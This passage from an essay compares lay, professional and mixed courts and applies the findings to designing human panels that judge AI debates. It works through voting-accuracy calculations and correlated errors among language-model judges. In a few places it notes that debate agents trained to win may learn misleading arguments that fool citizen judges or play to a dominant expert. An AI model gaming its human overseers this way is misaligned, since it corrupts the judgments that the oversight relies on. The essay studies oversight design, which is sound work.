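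If the bill passes, England will divide cases among different kinds of judges instead of mixing them on one bench. Juries will keep the gravest crimes, magistrates will take more of the lesser ones, and professional judges will decide complicated frauds. The mixed bench lost support because the government preferred a judge without magistrates and the campaigners preferred a jury. Langbein's argument would have favoured Leveson's proposal, which offered citizens a vote in cases that juries were too slow to reach. But the English opponents valued the juries they already had, and the delays did not persuade them to give them up.

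### From the courts to an AI debate

None of these lawyers and reformers was writing about AI, so applying their arguments to AI debates is an extrapolation.

Langbein compared courts by asking what defendants got when they did not get a jury. His method carries over well to AI debates, where the question is who would judge if a mixed panel did not. Often it would be a machine, either a model trained to predict human verdicts or, as in Google DeepMind's experiment, a weaker model. A mixed panel that decided a few hundred debates for a model to learn from could therefore be worth having, even if its experts did most of the talking.

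His point about speed applies less well to AI debates. A mixed court can drop the precautions of a jury trial because its professional judge knows how to weigh doubtful evidence. A heart specialist on a panel judging a debate about medical advice may be no better than anyone else at noticing that an agent has changed the subject, so the panel might still need rules about what the agents may say and instructions on how to judge.

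In the original design, the AI system learns only which side won. If a verdict gets its authority from the reasons that panel members exchanged, as in Yanase's defence, the members would also have to write those reasons down so that the people who later use the system could examine them.

The case for citizens alone may be stronger for AI debates than for courts. Each agent already has an incentive to expose its opponent's mistakes in terms a layperson can follow. If that incentive works, an expert on the panel adds little except pressure on the citizens. An expert could also distort training. If one economist regularly persuades the rest of the panel, agents trained to win will learn to address the economist, and the citizens' judgment will stop shaping the system even though they still vote.

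Korea's procedure suggests a way to limit this. Citizens could discuss the debate alone and call in an expert only if they were divided. The expert could explain the subject but not say who had argued better. But citizens who all made the same mistake would never hear from the expert.

Advocates of experts alone could argue that experts judge similar debates alike, which makes their verdicts easier for a model to learn to predict. Experts can also work quickly from a written transcript, much as Dutch judges work from a file. Consistency is a good argument when the question is whether a drug causes a side effect. But on a question like the promise to shelter a friend from the police, consistent verdicts may only show that the experts share an outlook, which training would then spread to everyone who used the system.

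Debates could also be divided up, as England divides its cases, with experts judging factual debates and citizens judging debates about values. This would fail for questions that combine facts and values. For instance, whether a city should close a school depends both on what happens to pupils who move and on how much a neighbourhood's attachment to its school should count.

### What the disagreement turns on

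Everyone in the dispute over dominance accepts that professionals influence citizens, but they disagree about how. The Korean jurors who relaxed their standard of proof may have done so because the judge was right, or because a judge said it. A transcript alone cannot show which. It would help to know how each member would have voted before the discussion, who changed whose mind, and whether those who changed their minds came closer to the right answer, where there was one. If citizens mostly followed the better argument, Japan's jury advocates would lose their main objection to a mixed bench. If citizens mostly followed rank, the deliberative defence would fail, because it requires citizens to influence professionals too. This would weaken Langbein's defence less, since he was partly comparing the mixed court with a court that has no citizens.

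The dispute about **accuracy** concerns questions that have a correct answer. Defenders of professional courts expect citizens to add errors. Murai's claim that lawyers have no special skill with facts implies that citizens would do about as well. Supporters of a mixed court also hope that the two groups make different mistakes and can correct each other's. This works only if the mistakes do differ and members speak up when they notice one. In the shadow juries, citizens often corrected one another without a judge, but they also misunderstood legal terms that a judge could quickly explain.

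Evidence about the expertise of professional judges may not apply to domain experts, whose skill is not in judging. It is also unclear what citizens are supposed to know that experts do not. Weber noticed that the Japanese reformers and the Supreme Court both spoke of a gap between judges' thinking and the public's, but neither said what the gap was. Designers of a mixed panel for AI debates would also have to say what citizens contribute on a given question, such as experience of living with the consequences, and whether the experts lack it.

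Finally, the three sides disagree about where **legitimacy** comes from. Jury advocates say it comes from citizens holding the power to decide, while in Yanase's theory it comes from the exchange of reasons. Defenders of professional courts say it comes from skill and from judgments that others can check. Public support does not clearly favour any of these views. The Dutch largely trust courts without citizens, and the English campaign for juries was strong enough to change government policy. According to Pivaty and colleagues, people generally seem to appreciate the system they are familiar with. No way of judging AI debates is familiar to the public yet, so neither a mixed panel nor a panel of citizens or experts alone could count on that kind of support.

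## Do professional judges dominate the citizens beside them?

Citizens on mixed courts seldom disagree openly with the professional judges, and when they do, they are usually the ones who change their votes. The voting rules do not explain this, because on most panels a citizen's vote counts for about as much as a professional's. But this pattern does not prove dominance, since some citizens may change their votes because they heard a better argument. Professionals dominate when a citizen gives way because of who the judge is, or never gets a chance to raise a doubt.

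Courts keep deliberations secret, so researchers can rarely observe whether judges dominate them. Most have asked the participants, and the answers depend on whom they asked.

### How often the two groups disagree

According to Hans and colleagues, Casper and Zeisel's *Lay Judges in the German Criminal Courts* (1972) indicated that lay judges rarely influenced verdicts on guilt but had some influence on sentences. Casper and Zeisel asked presiding judges about the lay judges who had sat beside them. They adapted the method from a study in the United States, in which Zeisel and Harry Kalven had asked judges whether they would have reached the same verdict as the jury.

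Casper, as quoted by Machura, summed up the same study more favourably, concluding that German lay judges exercise independent judgment and bring the community's values into the decision. Both readings can be right if lay judges form their own view and usually find that the professional shares it. Machura gives several reasons to expect such agreement. Police, prosecutors and a judge who reviews the file drop weak cases before trial. Defendants who confess still come before German lay judges, whereas in the United States a plea bargain would usually keep them away from a jury. German lay judges also tend to be middle-class and well educated, so their values often resemble the professionals'.

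The study could understate dominance because a presiding judge can report only the disagreements that were voiced. If a judge's rank keeps lay judges quiet, their doubts aren't counted.

Machura cites a study by Glöckner and Landsberg in which 67 lay judges said they would have favoured a different decision from the professionals' in 4 to 5 per cent of cases. In 1996 and 1997, Machura surveyed 151 lay judges at the local court in Bochum and 417 in Frankfurt. More than 70 per cent said that at least some cases during their service would have ended differently without lay judges.

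Both figures may be true of the same courts, although the second suggests far more influence. If lay judges changed the outcome in only 3 per cent of cases, someone who had sat in 40 cases would have about a 70 per cent chance (1 − 0.97⁴⁰) of having seen it happen at least once. Respondents may also like to think that their work made a difference.

German mixed courts seldom take formal votes, so votes there offer little evidence of whether judges dominate. The members talk until they seem to agree, and according to Machura many leave thinking the decision is roughly what they had in mind. Some may have changed their views considerably during the discussion without noticing, and a survey would not pick that up.

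In American and British research on juries, the judge, who takes no part in the deliberation, typically agrees with the verdict in 64 to 80 per cent of cases. On mixed courts, agreement appears to exceed 90 per cent. Hans (2008), in *Jury Systems Around the World*, suggests that this gap of at least 10 to 26 percentage points might be the best current estimate of how much members of a mixed court influence one another.

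This estimate is probably too high, because the two kinds of court hear different cases. Suppose everyone agrees in a share *u* of a mixed court's cases because those cases are clear, perhaps because the defendant has confessed. Suppose also that in the rest, lay and professional judges do not influence one another and agree at the rate *a* found for juries. The overall agreement rate is then *u* + (1 − *u*)*a*. If *a* is 0.8, the court reaches 90 per cent agreement when half its cases are clear, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If *a* is 0.64, 72 per cent of the cases must be clear.

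Sweden's low rate of disagreement is harder to explain in this way. Hans reports that lay and professional judges there disagree in only 1 to 3 per cent of criminal cases. With *a* at 0.8, between 85 and 95 per cent of all cases would have to be clear for the members to agree so often without influencing one another. Some influence seems likely, but the figures do not show who influenced whom.

Researchers have been able to study final votes in the Argentine province of Córdoba, where eight citizens sit with three professional judges and the presiding judge votes only to break a tie. According to Hans and colleagues, Bergoglio found that more than three-quarters of the verdicts were unanimous, and that citizens tended to be more lenient than professionals when the members split. Final votes are better evidence than memories, but they can't settle whether the judges dominate. A unanimous panel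 may have agreed from the start, or the judges may have persuaded several citizens, fairly or unfairly.

Counts of disagreements also miss any influence that citizens have by their presence. A judge who expects to defend a harsh sentence to a nurse and a bus driver may propose a milder one from the start, so no disagreement is recorded. Hans notes that no one had studied this effect systematically in mixed courts. Research on diverse juries and on medical boards with public members suggests that people may think differently when they expect to discuss a case in a mixed group. The medical boards are the closer parallel to a panel of domain experts and citizens.

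### Who gives way

In the German court of three, two lay judges can outvote the professional, but Rennig (2001) argues in *Influence of Lay Assessors and Giving Reasons for the Judgement* that they almost never do so unless they already agree when deliberation begins. A professional in the minority has a good chance of persuading one of them, whereas a lay judge in the minority is more likely to change their own mind than another judge's.

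On a panel of one professional and two lay judges, the professional prevails partly because of how the votes add up. If the lay judges disagree with each other, one of them probably sides with the professional, and those two form a majority. It is more revealing to compare a professional who is alone against two lay judges with a lay judge who is alone against the other two members. Both need to win somebody over, so they are in the same position under the voting rules. Yet the professional often succeeds and the lay judge rarely does, so the professional must have some advantage besides the vote.

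Rennig's evidence is anecdotal because deliberations are secret, which makes reliable counting difficult. It also doesn't establish why professional judges have the advantage. They have read the case file and know the law, so they may be right more often.

Lay judges also seem to have more influence when they outnumber the professionals. Machura considers this proven, and says they need a clear majority to have the most influence. When they are in the minority, professionals who have worked together for years can settle the case among themselves.

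Rennig's point about allies suggests one reason. If each of the other citizens has a one-in-three chance of sharing a particular doubt, a German lay judge with one lay colleague will find an ally a third of the time. A Japanese lay judge (saiban-in) with five will find at least one ally 87 per cent of the time, since 1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.87. This assumes that the citizens form their doubts independently and are willing to voice them.

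Professionals can also resist after losing the vote. Rennig points out that an outvoted judge can word the court's reasons to undermine the verdict on appeal. Machura collects other tactics from the German literature. Some outvoted judges have let the parties know that they disagreed, or put obvious mistakes into the written judgment so that a higher court would overturn it. Others have found excuses to postpone a case because they did not want to work with the lay judges assigned that day. Nobody knows how common this is, and Rennig called for research on it.

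Even a judge who would never do such things can tell the lay judges that the appeal court will see the case differently, which Machura describes as a powerful argument. Lay judges have little means of checking the claim, and if they believe it, they have less reason to insist on their own view.

### How rank turns into influence

Sociologists have a general account of why some members of a group carry more weight than others, called status characteristics theory. Kutnjak Ivković (2015), in *Ears of the Deaf*, applies it to mixed courts. The theory concerns groups whose members work together on a task, and it has five steps:

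1. Members differ in ways that others take as signs of ability. Some signs are specific to the task, such as legal training or experience in weighing evidence. Others are diffuse, such as education or occupation, which people associate with ability in general.
2. A sign starts to matter when it distinguishes members from one another or bears on the task.
3. Members then apply the sign to the task unless something shows that it is irrelevant. This is the burden-of-proof hypothesis, because the burden falls on anyone who wants to discount the sign.
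4. Members combine all the signs into a single expectation of how much each person, including themselves, will contribute.
5. These expectations shape behaviour. People of whom the group expects more get more chances to speak and a warmer reception when they do, so they have more influence on the result.

Low expectations of lay judges can reinforce themselves, because a lay judge who rarely gets to speak has few chances to show good judgment.

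The third step explains how influence can spread beyond a person's skill. Legal training does not teach people to tell whether a nervous witness is lying, but a lay judge may defer to a professional on that as well as on the law. The same could happen on a mixed panel that hears an AI debate about whether a frail patient should have a dangerous operation. A surgeon on the panel knows more than the others about the danger, but they may also defer to the surgeon on the separate question of how much danger an extra year of life is worth.

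In 1993 Kutnjak Ivković surveyed 56 professional judges, 175 lay judges, 40 state attorneys and 102 other lawyers in two regions of Croatia, and used the theory to interpret their answers. Lay judges rarely asked questions during trials and only sometimes had the opportunity. The professional judges and lawyers did not think these questions were very important. Deliberations typically began with the professional judge summing up the evidence. Disagreements were rare, and lay judges rarely outvoted the professionals. Respondents thought that lay judges in big cities disagreed with the professionals more than those in small towns.

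Professional judges described the lay judges' comments during deliberations as infrequent and only somewhat important. Hans reports that the lay judges said they commented more often than that.

These answers fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, because they record perceptions, and the theory predicts that people of high status will undervalue what people of low status say. The professionals may have rated the lay judges' comments as minor because they were minor, or because they expected little from the lay judges and missed what was useful. The opening summary complicates the evidence further, since whoever gives it can steer the discussion, whatever their rank.

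Machura's survey of German administrative courts, which decide disputes between citizens and public authorities, allows a more demanding test. In 2000, Machura questioned 301 lay judges in the states of Hesse and Saxony-Anhalt and analysed which of them had got an opinion accepted when a professional judge disagreed. Formal education made no difference, although better-educated lay judges should have succeeded more often if general signs of status were important. Gender and years of service made no difference either, and younger lay judges succeeded more often than older ones.

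Lay judges were more successful if they had read the case file, spoke up more often, had enough opportunity to state their view or felt that the professionals accepted them. They were less successful if their ideas differed strongly from the court's usual decisions.

A defender of the theory could reply that the differences among lay judges are small compared with the gap between any lay judge and a professional. The theory also explains why German professionals tend to respect lay judges with special expertise more than others, such as those in youth courts who have experience in education. But reading the file gives lay judges knowledge without raising their rank, so the finding about the file suggests that part of what looks like deference to rank is a lack of information. The finding may also reflect effort, because the people who read files may be the ones who would argue hard anyway.

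Hungary offers a way to separate the influence of law from that of culture, because its mixed courts survived the change from communist to democratic rule. *Hungarian mixed court without representativity* (Badó, 2017) describes a survey of lay and professional judges, the first in more than fifty years. The researchers suspected that lay judges owed their poor reputation more to myth and lawyers' sense of superiority than to the opinions of people who had served. *Empirical Research into the Relationships Between Professional and Lay Judges* (Badó, Feleky and Lőrinczi, 2018) assumed that the difference in status would discourage lay judges from taking part, despite their equal rights in law. It also assumed that they would participate more than Kálmán Kulcsár's team had found under communism, although the relevant laws had not changed. If participation did rise under the same laws, the wider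 culture must affect how freely citizens speak. But neither assumption is evidence of what happens in Hungarian courts.

### Arguments, rank and control of the agenda

A citizen may follow a professional judge for three reasons. Suppose a lay judge doubts a witness who identified the accused in the street at night.

- **Better arguments.** The judge points out that the witness stood under a street lamp, as the police photographs show. The lay judge can look at the photographs and would have accepted the same point from anybody.
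- **Rank.** The judge says that, after twenty years on the bench, one learns to recognise an honest witness. The lay judge cannot check this and accepts it because a judge said it.
- **Control of the agenda.** The judge opens the deliberation by asking how long the sentence should be. The lay judge assumes that everyone else has settled the question of guilt and keeps quiet.

Only the second and third are dominance. In a real deliberation they are often mixed. Austrian researchers found that professional judges could persuade dissenting lay judges by citing the courts' usual practice, which only the professionals know. A German lay judge told Machura that lay judges often ask how courts have decided similar cases, and that the answer lets the professional judge steer the decision. The usual sentence is a good reason to change one's mind, because similar cases should be treated alike. But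 a lay judge who cannot look it up has to trust the professional judge's account of it.

One could tell the first two reasons apart by having a different person make the same argument. If it persuades just as well when a citizen makes it, rank does not explain its influence. Changing who presides, or the order of the questions, would show how much depends on the agenda. The court surveys could not make these comparisons because, in the courts they covered, the same person usually had legal training, knew the file and presided.

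Whoever controls the agenda can decide a verdict without changing anyone's mind. In a Japanese murder trial, for example, a panel of three professional judges and six citizens (saiban-in) can convict only if it finds that the accused was the attacker and that the attacker meant to kill.

| Members | Was the accused the attacker? | Did the attacker mean to kill? | Guilty of murder? |
|---|---|---|---|
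| Three professionals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three saiban-in | Yes | No | No |
| The other three saiban-in | No | Yes | No |
| **Votes for "yes"** | **6 of 9** | **6 of 9** | **3 of 9** |

If the panel votes once, on whether the accused is guilty of murder, it acquits by six votes to three. If it votes on each question in turn and treats the answers as settled, it convicts, although all six citizens think the accused is not guilty of murder. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. A presiding judge might choose the second method without wanting to dominate anyone. Some Japanese judges have argued that panels need to work through a case issue by issue so that the court can write adequate reasons for its judgment.

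After one Japanese mock trial, a citizen who took part expressed surprise at how suddenly the panel had reached a guilty verdict. American jury researchers distinguish panels that vote before arguing from panels that go through the evidence before voting. According to Hans and colleagues, early voting lets coalitions form, whereas delaying the vote probably helps the group recall more facts. Whoever chooses the method also influences the outcome.

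Morimoto (2025), in *The Reality of Deliberations in Japanese Saiban-in Trials*, studied moments when a lay judge gives an opinion and a professional judge responds with a question. Morimoto found that the two groups differed in how they evaluated the claims of the prosecution and the defence, how they connected an opinion to the reasons for it, and the order in which they thought the panel should discuss things. By asking questions or seeking confirmation, the professionals guided the lay judges towards their own approach.

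Suppose a lay judge says that the accused seemed sorry and so cannot have planned the crime. A professional might ask which evidence shows that there was no plan, and suggest leaving remorse until the panel discusses the sentence. The question may improve the lay judge's reasoning, since remorse after a crime is weak evidence about whether it was planned. But it also lets the professional decide what counts as a reason and when members may raise it. Morimoto sees these questions as a response to the practical difficulty of leading a mixed panel. The study describes the steering in detail but does not show how much it changed the lay judges' votes or whether it improved the verdicts.

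Experiments can go further because the researcher decides who gets which advantage. While Japan was planning its reform, a researcher staged mock deliberations among members of unequal status to see whether citizens could take an independent part. A later Japanese experiment varied who presided and how much information each member had. Professional judges in real courts hold both advantages, but this design can separate the effect of controlling the agenda from the effect of knowing more. However, someone who takes the chair for an afternoon lacks the standing of a career judge, so rank probably has less influence in the laboratory than in court.

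### What a presiding judge can change

Dominance varies from one court to another, which suggests that presiding judges can reduce it. *In the Name of the People* (2021), a study of German criminal courts, found that lay judges are most active during deliberations, especially if the presiding judge accepts them as partners with equal rights. Machura's surveys show that good presiding judges do this by briefing the lay judges on the case before the hearing, without pushing them towards a conclusion. In administrative courts, longer briefings let lay judges ask about the case and ask for particular questions to be raised at the hearing. During the deliberation, good presiding judges explain the law, leave lay judges enough time to speak and try to understand their views.

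Machura describes authoritarian presiding judges who silence everyone else on the bench, including junior professional judges whose careers depend on them. Junior professionals, like lay judges, seldom ask questions in court. Rank therefore affects who speaks even among people with the same legal training, and a panel of domain experts could have the same problem if one of them were a famous professor.

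Whether professional judges dominate depends on the court as well as the individuals. Machura found the Bochum court friendly to lay judges, with almost a family atmosphere, whereas professional judges in Frankfurt were more likely to concentrate on finishing cases quickly. Courts also give new lay judges little preparation. Introductory seminars tend to be short, and some judges use them to warn about behaviour that would disqualify a lay judge but say little about lay judges' rights.

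Most German lay judges speak well of the professionals. About 80 per cent of those in Bochum and Frankfurt rated cooperation on their most recent day in court as good or very good. In the administrative courts, 71 per cent felt that the presiding judge had treated them very fairly on their last day of service. When Machura asked how fairly the professionals had treated them over their whole period in office, only 47 per cent chose "very fair", perhaps because it is easier to praise a single good day than several years.

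Fair treatment may give lay judges more influence, but lay judges whose opinions prevailed may also be more likely to remember the presiding judge as fair. Machura's analysis accounts for several other differences between respondents, but it cannot rule out the second explanation because all the answers come from the same questionnaire.

Satisfaction is an even less reliable guide to influence. In Frankfurt, Machura found a minority of lay judges who were inclined to accept whatever an authority said. They took part in deliberations less often than the others, yet were more satisfied with their earlier service. A court whose lay judges were all like this would do well in a satisfaction survey but get little independent judgment from them. In Bochum, however, the same trait made no significant difference.

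The Japanese courts may face this problem on a larger scale. *Lay judges and the hesitant shift in Japan's criminal trial culture* (Vanoverbeke, 2025) examined the Supreme Court's surveys and statistics together with interviews and testimony from former saiban-in. Vanoverbeke found that professional judges manage their courts to maintain harmony and avoid dissatisfaction among the saiban-in. Vanoverbeke suggests that this control may also discourage the saiban-in from participating actively and critically, and so protect the legal culture that the reform was meant to challenge. People who volunteer to talk about their service may differ from those who do not.

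A friendly presiding judge can therefore encourage citizens to speak or make them reluctant to spoil the mood, depending on whether the judge wants to hear disagreement. Machura proposes choosing presiding judges for openness and fairness, and training lay judges to play an active role. Hans and colleagues suggest comparing two procedures that rely less on the judge's character. Lay judges could give their views before any professional speaks, or they could discuss the case among themselves before the whole panel meets.

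Either procedure would go further than the German rule, under which lay judges vote first but only after the professionals have explained the case. Having lay judges discuss the case first would also give a citizen with a doubt a chance to find an ally before hearing from a professional judge, the person most likely to talk them out of it.

A mixed panel for AI debates could avoid some of these problems. Every member can read the same transcript, so no expert would have a private file. A neutral coordinator could lead the discussion, as in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, so the experts would not control the agenda. Rank is harder to remove, because the panel needs the experts for their knowledge and the citizens will know who they are. But the discussion need not be secret, so researchers could record it and compare it with a private first ballot. They could also give the same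 argument to an expert on one panel and a citizen on another, which no court could do in a real trial.

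## Does a panel of unequal members decide more accurately?

Citizens may be right to defer to experts if the experts are usually correct. When a question has a correct answer, we can calculate a panel's accuracy from the accuracy of its members.

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about people voting on a question with two possible answers. If each voter is right more than half the time, and they judge independently, a majority of them is more likely to be right than any one of them. The majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. Such results are the technical core of the argument that democracy tends to reach correct decisions, as Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) explain in *Jury Theorems*.

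Condorcet assumed that all voters are equally accurate, but the members of a mixed panel differ in accuracy. In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, Shapley and Grofman (1984) extended the theory to groups with unequally accurate members. They warned that it does not apply when people's goals differ so much that they cannot agree on what makes one answer better than another. It therefore fits a debate about a drug's side effects, but not one about whether to shelter a friend from the police.

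### Citizens, experts or both

Suppose that each citizen is right 60 per cent of the time and each expert 80 per cent, and that all of them vote independently. These figures are illustrative, and experiments have measured how accurate real judges of debates are. Nine citizens deciding by majority are right when at least five of them are:

Σ (k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁹⁻ᵏ = 0.733

Three experts are right when all three are, or when exactly two are:

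0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

It would take roughly 40 such citizens to match the three experts. If three experts and six citizens sit on one panel, the same numbers as in Japan's larger mixed court, and each has one vote, the panel needs five correct votes out of nine. The number of citizens who must be right therefore depends on how many experts are right.

| Experts who are right | Probability | Citizens who must also be right | Probability that enough citizens are | Product |
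|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.512 | at least 2 of 6 | 0.959 | 0.491 |
| 2 | 0.384 | at least 3 of 6 | 0.821 | 0.315 |
| 1 | 0.096 | at least 4 of 6 | 0.544 | 0.052 |
| 0 | 0.008 | at least 5 of 6 | 0.233 | 0.002 |
| **Total** | **1.000** | | | **0.860** |

The mixed panel is right 86.0 per cent of the time, much more often than nine citizens but less often than the three experts alone. The citizens overturn a wrong expert majority on 5.4 per cent of questions and a correct one on 9.0 per cent.

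Feld and Grofman (1984), in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, proved a related rule for groups in which everyone is right at least half the time. Adding a person who is more accurate than the group's majority vote makes that vote more accurate. Adding someone less accurate might not, and here each citizen (60 per cent) is far less accurate than the three experts' majority vote (89.6 per cent).

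*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* also found that doctors' pooled readings of spine images were more accurate than any individual reader's when the readers were about equally good. When the readers differed too much, the best one was more accurate alone.

### Weighting the votes

Equal votes are not the only option. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), the economists Nitzan and Paroush worked out which voting rule gives a group of unequal members the best chance of being right. If the members judge independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand, each vote should have the weight

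w = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that the member is right. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds that the member is right, which are 4 to 1 for an expert and 1.5 to 1 for a citizen. Odds from independent sources multiply, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum of votes. An expert's vote weighs ln 4 = 1.386 and a citizen's ln 1.5 = 0.405, so one expert counts for about 3.4 citizens. Somebody who is right half the time gets no weight at all.

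Suppose two experts say that a drug is safe, while the third expert and five of the six citizens say it is not. One expert on each side cancels out, leaving one expert's odds of 4 to 1 for "safe". One citizen on each side also cancels out, and the remaining four citizens give odds of 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1 to 1 for "not safe". The panel should therefore decide that the drug isn't safe. If only four citizens had sided with the lone expert, the citizens' odds would have been 1.5² = 2.25 to 1, and the panel should have decided that the drug is safe.

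In practice, this rule lets the experts decide whenever they are unanimous. When they split, their majority wins unless at least five citizens support the third expert. The panel's accuracy is then

0.512 + (0.384 × 0.959) + (0.096 × 0.233) = 0.903.

The mixed panel is now 90.3 per cent accurate, slightly better than the experts alone (89.6 per cent), but six people have to sit through every debate to gain those 0.7 percentage points.

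Less accurate members can help more when the experts may tie. Shapley and Grofman give the example of a group with two members who are right 90 per cent of the time and three who are right 60 per cent. A simple majority is right 87.7 per cent of the time, less often than either of the best two alone. Accuracy rises to 92.7 per cent if the votes are weighted so that the two best members decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they do not.

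### When the experts share their errors

Independence is a strong assumption for experts, who may have studied the same textbooks and learned the same mistakes. In the extreme case, the three experts always agree, whether they are right or wrong. Alone, they are then right only 80 per cent of the time, because the second and third opinions add nothing to the first. If six independent citizens join them with equal votes, accuracy rises to

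(0.8 × 0.959) + (0.2 × 0.233) = 0.814.

The optimal weights for independent experts now reduce accuracy back to 80 per cent, because three experts with 3.4 votes each always outvote six citizens. Shapley and Grofman propose giving a bloc of people who err together the weight of one voter, so the three experts together would count for 3.4 citizens. On this panel, that leads to the same verdicts as giving each expert one vote, so equal votes are already optimal.

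| Panel | Experts err independently | Experts always err together |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts alone | 89.6% | 80.0% |
| Six citizens and three experts, equal votes | 86.0% | 81.4% |
| The same nine, with 3.4 votes for each expert | 90.3% | 80.0% |
| The same nine, with every citizen copying the expert majority | 89.6% | 80.0% |

Real experts probably fall somewhere between the two columns. Suppose they give one shared answer on a fraction *s* of questions and judge the rest independently. The experts alone are then right with probability 0.896 − 0.096*s*, and the mixed panel with equal votes is right with probability 0.860 − 0.046*s*. The mixed panel is more accurate only if *s* exceeds about 0.72, so citizens with equal votes improve the result only when the experts' errors overlap heavily.

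AI judges can make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 pairs of sentences with the majority answer of 100 people. The models' majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, about as often as the best single model (71.8 per cent). Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94 per cent. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9.1 per cent of the pairs.

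Kohli summarised the overlap with a formula from survey statistics. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel carries as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. However many judges with that correlation join the panel, it can never be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6, independent votes. Choosing models from different companies did little to help, because their errors overlapped almost as much as those of models from the same company.

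*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar shortfall with ten other AI judges, whose votes were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. But a panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of data labels for online shopping, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet together they beat each one alone. Models from different families shared fewer errors than models from the same family, and most of the benefit came from that variety.

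People seem to overlap less than models do. Kohli estimated that ten of the human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the data set. But they were not specialists in a common field, so three heart specialists might overlap more. If the specialists overlapped as much as the AI judges, with a correlation of 0.39, *s* would be 0.39 in the simple model above. They would then be right 85.9 per cent of the time alone and 84.2 per cent with six citizens added on equal votes, so that much overlap would not justify adding the citizens.

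Citizens can share errors too, and theirs are more dangerous because six citizens can outvote three experts. If all six always voted alike, the panel would be right only 60 per cent of the time. This is a particular risk in AI debate because the agents learn to use whatever wins, and a misleading argument that fools one citizen may well fool the other five. An error that all three experts share is equally useful to an agent.

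A mixed panel gains most when the two groups make different mistakes. Experiments on medical diagnosis support this, although they combined doctors with AI systems rather than citizens with experts. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups with several of each did best because people and AI systems erred in systematically different ways, so one could make up for the other's mistakes. The experiments used written case descriptions, not real patients. It remains to be shown that citizens' mistakes differ from experts' in a similarly useful way.

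### When citizens follow the experts

Citizens who don't adopt an error that the experts share can correct it, but lay judges in court often defer to the professionals. If every citizen copies the experts' majority, the panel is as accurate as the experts alone. Compared with a panel where citizens vote independently and all votes count equally, copying raises accuracy from 86.0 to 89.6 per cent when the experts err independently, and lowers it from 81.4 to 80.0 per cent when they err together.

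Citizens can therefore help the panel by copying the experts' majority, if they know that the experts are better informed and do not share one another's errors. But if all six citizens follow the expert who speaks first, that expert controls seven of the nine votes. The panel is then right 80 per cent of the time, even if the other two experts judge independently.

*The significance of independent decisions in uncertain dichotomous choice situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) generalizes this argument. As long as a group weights its votes optimally and members' skills stay the same, independent voting is at least as accurate as voting in which some members follow others. Members who only copy should get no weight, since their votes add no information. If the group must weight all votes equally, however, copying a better judge can improve the result, as it does here. Nitzan and Paroush saw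 their theorem as a reason for secret voting, which helps keep judgments independent. A private first ballot would serve the same purpose on a mixed panel.

The condition about skills matters because people can learn from one another. An expert who explains how a drug trial works may help a citizen judge the debate better, and the citizen may still disagree with the expert. Such explanations could improve the panel's accuracy more than any change in the voting rule. With three independent experts and equal votes, the mixed panel is as accurate as the experts alone once each citizen is right about 64 per cent of the time. If an explanation raised each citizen's accuracy to 70 per cent and their votes remained independent, the panel would be right 93.8 per cent of the time.

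Discussion can also spread mistakes. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small language models judge whether answers were correct, then criticise one another's verdicts for up to five rounds. In every arrangement they tried, the group was less accurate than its strongest member alone. They suggest that a bare verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the judges little to learn from, so a confident but wrong judge can talk another out of the right answer. When the judges voted without discussion, the best panel of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes.

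### When nobody knows how accurate the members are

All these calculations assume that someone knows how often each member is right. Feld and Grofman objected that groups often lack this information, and that weighting votes by ability is often impractical even when they have it. But *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) reports that when a group has only partial information about its members' skills, following the best expert is far more likely to be the optimal rule than a simple majority.

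Shapley and Grofman suggested estimating a member's accuracy from their record on questions with known answers. A mixed panel could do this by judging test debates whose answers are hidden from its members. The estimates need not be precise. On the panel of six citizens and three experts, any expert weight between two and four citizens' votes gives the same verdict in every possible case. If the citizens are right 60 per cent of the time, those weights are optimal for any expert accuracy from about 69 to 83 per cent. The harder problem is that a member's record on test debates may not predict their accuracy on debates whose answers nobody knows.

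Without test questions, a group could estimate its members' accuracy by asking them to rate one another or by counting how often each agrees with the majority. Shapley and Grofman report that agreement is a good stand-in for accuracy under fairly reasonable assumptions. Agreement is a poor guide if some members share errors or copy one another, because they then look accurate just because they agree. Kohli tried a method that estimates each judge's error rate from the votes alone, and it scored 70.7 per cent, below the 72.0 per cent of a plain majority vote. Weighting the model judges by their measured accuracy raised the score only to 72.2 per cent, since no set of weights can produce a correct answer that none of the judges gave.

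Test questions can also show how far members' errors overlap. Two experts who each get 20 of 100 questions wrong should miss about four of the same questions if their errors are independent, and all 20 if they always err together. Checking the citizens' answers to the questions the experts missed would show whether the citizens could have corrected them.

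## What experiments on judging AI debates have found

People with no special knowledge who read a single AI debate pick the right side about 58 per cent of the time, close to the 60 per cent assumed for citizens in the calculations above. The figure comes from the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, who tested 507 people online, some alone and some in groups.

### How a debate changes one person's answer

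The researchers chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. For each topic they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, one true and one false. A participant judging alone went through four steps:

1. They chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that fly faster than sound.
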